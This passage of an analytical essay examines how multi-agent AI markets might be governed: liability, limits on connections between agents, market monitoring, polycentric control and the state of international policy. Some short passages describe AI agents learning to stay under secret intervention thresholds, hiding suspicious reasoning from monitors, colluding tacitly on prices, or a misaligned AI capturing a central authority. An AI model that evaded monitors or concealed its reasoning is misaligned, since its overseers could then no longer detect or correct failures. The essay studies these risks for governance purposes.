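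Liability rules give the owners of AI systems a reason to be careful by making somebody pay for harm. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, point out that a court must first decide which AI caused the harm. Agents can copy themselves, split and merge, and what looks like one agent is often several running on different models. Registering an owner for each agent would solve part of this problem, because the owner stays the same when the agent divides. But the fault may lie with the company that built the model, and Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, finds that the largest gaps in liability concern those companies. And if a market crashes because 10,000 agents each sold a few shares, no owner has caused enough of the loss to be worth suing.

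Agents will also make deals that their owners didn't intend. Reid and colleagues imagine a company that lets its purchasing agent spend $20,000, then realises it meant $10,000 and lowers the limit. The agent checked its limit only when the negotiation began, so it agrees to a price above the new limit. In another example, two agents accept the same written order for 18 units of coffee for delivery on 03-07-2026. The buyer expects 18 bags on 7 March, and the supplier plans to send 18 crates on 3 July.

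A marketplace could prevent many such mistakes by defining its terms, making agents confirm their limits before they commit, and giving owners time to cancel. An arbitrator could settle the remaining disputes. However, arbitrators and courts work at human speed, so they can award compensation after a fast-moving failure but can't stop it.

### Limits on how agents connect

A market's operator can also limit the damage in advance by deciding which agents may deal with one another. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind consider markets in which agents trade partly apart from the human economy. They use "permeability" to mean the degree to which events in one economy affect the other. They expect a vast and highly permeable agent economy to emerge by accident unless people design something else.

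One proposal is a separate currency for agents. If two assistants wanted to book the same holiday home, one could give way in exchange for agent currency and spend it on something its owner wants more. Authorities could control how much of this currency agents convert into ordinary money. If agents held the equivalent of $1 billion and could convert only $10 million a day, a panic among them would move at most 1% of their holdings into the human economy each day. This would give people time to respond, but owners who feared being locked in might try to cash out early, as Chinese investors did before trading halts in 2016.

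Tomašev and colleagues accept that a completely sealed market would be useless, because agents have to obtain things that people want. Separation also protects people less as more of the economy moves inside the market. No single owner controls how permeable the market is, and each owner gains by connecting its agents to more customers and services, even if everybody would be safer with fewer connections. Somebody therefore has to negotiate or impose the limit.

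Davenport (2026), in *It's the Agents, Stupid!*, would go further and outlaw large swarms, arguing that people can keep track of only a small group of agents, perhaps fewer than ten. Such a law would be simple to state, but it would ban useful groups, such as the agents that searched for security flaws together in Anthropic's experiment. It might also fail to prevent large swarms, since 1,000 owners with nine agents each would have 9,000 agents that could deal with one another. By May's reasoning, limiting each agent's connections would address the danger more directly than limiting how many agents each owner has.

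Regulators could also require variety, for example by limiting the share of agents in a market that run on one model. Owners would have to disclose which models their agents run on, because one company normally can't see what another company's agent uses. The rule might still achieve little, because Kohli's simulation suggests that whether agents react differently can matter more than whether they come from different companies.

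### Watching the whole market and stepping in

Limits set in advance can't cover every situation, so Reid and colleagues also describe ways for the operator of a shared market to monitor all the agents together and intervene. For example, they discuss the danger of shopping agents all switching to the cheapest seller at once.

Suppose two electricity sellers have 1,000 customers between them. Each charges $100 when it has 500 customers, adding 10 cents for each customer above 500 and subtracting 10 cents for each one below. If one has 510 customers, it charges $101 and its rival charges $99. The agents of all 510 customers switch to the rival, which then has 1,000 customers and charges $150, while the first seller's price falls to $50. Now all 1,000 agents switch to the first seller, and the prices swing between $50 and $150 indefinitely.

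One remedy is a compulsory delay between an agent's decision and the transaction, which Reid and colleagues take from *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025). The delay gives people time to notice a problem. But if every agent waits the same 24 hours, they all still switch together, and the swings continue more slowly. Staggering the switches works better. If only five customers a day may leave the more expensive seller, the two sellers have 500 customers each after two days, and the price settles at $100.

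An operator can also set thresholds that trigger increasingly strong responses, from slowing the agents down to pausing the whole market. Reid and colleagues recommend this for shared resources, because an owner who voluntarily takes less leaves more for its rivals. They want the exact thresholds kept secret so that agents can't learn to stay just below them. But then owners can't tell whether the operator is applying its rules fairly. An independent auditor could check the thresholds without publishing them.

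Collusion between sellers is harder to detect when they don't communicate. Reid and colleagues cite a study of German petrol stations, where margins in local markets with two or three stations rose by roughly 36% after the stations adopted pricing algorithms that had no way to communicate. A marketplace operator could look for prices that rise together and suspend those sellers. But honest sellers also raise their prices together when their costs go up, for example after a bad coffee harvest, so an automatic suspension could punish them too. The operator could also read the agents' written reasoning, but if developers then trained agents to avoid suspicious reasoning, the agents might learn to hide it.

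Companies often discover failures and tell no one outside, so others may repeat them. Reid and colleagues propose that participants in a shared market agree to report incidents to one another. American aviation encourages reporting by protecting pilots who report their own mistakes. Since 1976, they have been able to send these reports to NASA, which removes their names. The regulator normally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days. Owners of AI agents might need similar protection, with exceptions for serious harm.

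All these measures work only where somebody runs the market. Suppose an attacker corrupts a popular online tool that agents at dozens of unrelated companies use. Each company might see only one small anomaly, and none could disconnect the others' agents. Many platforms would have to act together to stop the spread, but Reid and colleagues say that they have no forum for doing so and that it is unclear whether the law would protect a platform that halted other people's business. They expect arrangements for acting together to be easier to build now than after large numbers of agents depend on the existing systems.

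### Several authorities with different powers

Many authorities can share control without one of them ruling the rest. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied how people manage shared pastures, forests, fisheries and irrigation systems. In Alanya, Turkey, about 100 fishers disagreed over who could use the best sites. From the 1970s, they drew lots for named sites each September and moved one site along every day, so that everyone had a turn at the best ones. If anyone cheated, the fisher whose turn it was would confront them, so the fishers did most of the monitoring themselves with almost no extra effort.

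In *Governing the Commons* (1990), Ostrom identified eight conditions that such lasting arrangements tended to share. The right-hand column of the table shows what each might mean for AI agents.

| Ostrom's condition | Possible version for AI agents |
|---|---|
| Clear boundaries around the resource and its users | A register of agents allowed to use a shared computer system |
| Rules that fit local conditions | Different limits for share trading and hotel bookings |
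| Most people affected by the rules can help to change them | Owners and customers vote on a marketplace's terms |
| Monitors who are users or answer to them | Participants can inspect the usage records |
| Penalties that start small and increase | A warning, then slower access, then exclusion |
| Quick, cheap ways to settle disputes | An arbitrator who can reverse a sale within a day |
| Governments respect the users' right to organise | Competition law lets rivals agree on safety limits |
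| Several layers of organisation in large systems | A marketplace, a national regulator and an international body each handle problems of their own size |

A 2010 review of 91 later studies found good support for these conditions. But the groups in Ostrom's own cases had between 50 and 15,000 members, who often knew one another and expected their children to use the same resource. By contrast, owners of AI agents may be anonymous and may replace their agents every few months. The conditions also concern whether an arrangement lasts, not whether it is good for outsiders. A price-fixing cartel, for example, can have clear membership, careful monitoring and penalties that increase with each offence.

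Virgilio Almeida and two co-authors apply this approach, called polycentric control, to AI agents. They regard agents as both actors and institutions, and want several forms of oversight to keep people in control (Berkman Klein Center, *Governing AI Agents with Democratic ‘Algorithmic Institutions’*, 2026).

Baronchelli reaches a similar conclusion by rejecting Hobbes's proposal that everyone escape the state of nature by submitting to a single sovereign. Hobbes also wrote that someone who authorises a representative is bound by what the representative agrees to. That principle covers a single deal between two AI agents, but not the going prices and standard terms that thousands of agents settle on as they deal with one another. No owner has authorised these, yet everybody then has to accept them.

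Baronchelli expects a few large platforms to control their own agents tightly, with nobody able to settle disputes between platforms. He would prefer to give different powers to different institutions, as markets do. In American share trading, for example, an exchange can pause trading, the SEC can write rules and investigate, and a court can award damages, but none of them can do all three.

Baronchelli also proposes judging any such arrangement by whether a person harmed by the combined actions of many agents can reach someone with the authority to put it right. In a study he cites, AI models choosing between similar products or academic papers preferred descriptions written by AI, and did so more strongly than human judges. If many employers used such models to sort applications, people who wrote their own might be rejected everywhere. Each employer could blame the model, and the developer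 could answer that it had not rejected anyone itself. To meet Baronchelli's test, some institution would need the power to make them fix the problem.

Dividing power among several authorities can fail if each waits for another to act, or if owners move their agents to wherever the rules are weakest. The competing AI systems that David Brin proposes would need referees for the same reason.

### One authority above all the others

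Shared control can tolerate some cheating, as a fishery can survive a few poachers, but Nick Bostrom argues for a stronger authority to deal with dangers where a single cheat could cause catastrophe. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, where a "black ball" is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. If AI agents made it easy for anyone to create a deadly plague, and one person in ten million wanted to, there would be 800 such people in a world of 8 billion, and fining them afterwards would come too late to prevent the harm.

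Bostrom concludes that a civilisation facing such a technology would need extremely effective policing to stop individuals, and effective global governance to stop states from using similar weapons or racing to build them. This would require watching almost everyone and being able to overrule any government. He acknowledges that these powers would themselves be dangerous, and presents them as what safety might require if such a technology exists, rather than as a plan to adopt at once.

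The authority's own leaders, a political faction or a misaligned AI could capture it and use its powers against everyone else. The economist Bryan Caplan argued in 2008 that a totalitarian world government might last much longer than past tyrannies, because its subjects would have no freer and richer country to compare it with. Even well-meaning leaders could make a mistake that affected the whole world at once, and their control might appear to succeed while the system grew more fragile, as happened when foresters suppressed small fires.

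Whether a central authority is worth the risk of its capture depends on how dangerous the world would be without it. Suppose 100 groups each have a 0.1% chance of causing a global catastrophe in any year. The chance of at least one catastrophe is then about 9.5% a year, and almost 100% over a century. An authority that removed this danger but had a 1% chance of being captured each year would have a 63% chance of capture within the century. That is terrible, but it may still be better than an almost certain catastrophe. If each group's chance were only 0.001% a year, the risk of catastrophe over the century would be about 9.5%, and the authority would be the greater danger. Better defences can therefore weaken the case for central authority by making each group less able to cause a catastrophe.

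A central authority could also have one narrow power. In 2025 Buterin, despite his preference for decentralised defence, suggested a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two in an emergency. Large AI chips would keep running only if three international bodies all signed an authorisation every week. The signatures would cover every chip or none, so the bodies couldn't use them to favour one owner. But any of the three could stop all these chips by refusing to sign, and the plan would fail if a country made chips that ran without the signatures.

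### What exists in December 2026

Governments have not agreed on anything close to a central authority. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump in September 2026, is voluntary. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) reports that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year.

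Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security in November 2026, but the United States and China did not. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026), the signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but the Call sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. Britain plans to use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact". In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (November 2026), the Prime Minister's office lists the compact's aims as human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

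None of the commitments in these accounts specifically covers interactions between agents with different owners. The Paris Call comes closest, since its alerts could warn others about a failure spreading between companies. But it creates no shared identities for agents, no way to settle disputes between their owners and no power to pause agents across platforms. Auditors who examine one company at a time could also miss failures that appear only when its agents interact with someone else's.

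Chatham House, a British foreign-policy institute, expects that countries will find it very hard to agree on stronger international rules before a crisis. The United States has little reason to accept limits on its leading companies, and China can't accept inspections that give outsiders access to confidential models. Regulators also have far less money than the companies they oversee. Industry estimates put the largest cloud companies' capital spending at $527 billion in 2026, while the European Union set aside about €1 billion to implement and enforce its AI Act. Chatham House therefore suggests that durable governance may emerge only after a crisis, when doing nothing does politicians more harm than cooperating.

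The Flash Crash fits this pattern, since American exchanges began pausing trading in individual shares within weeks of it. But a crisis can also produce bad rules, such as the American policy of fire suppression that followed the fires of 1910. A gradual loss of human influence might never produce a crisis sharp enough to force an agreement, and new rules might come too late after a collapse that is hard to reverse. Governments could prepare by testing shared identities, incident reports and pauses on a small scale now, so that they don't have to improvise when there is political will to act.
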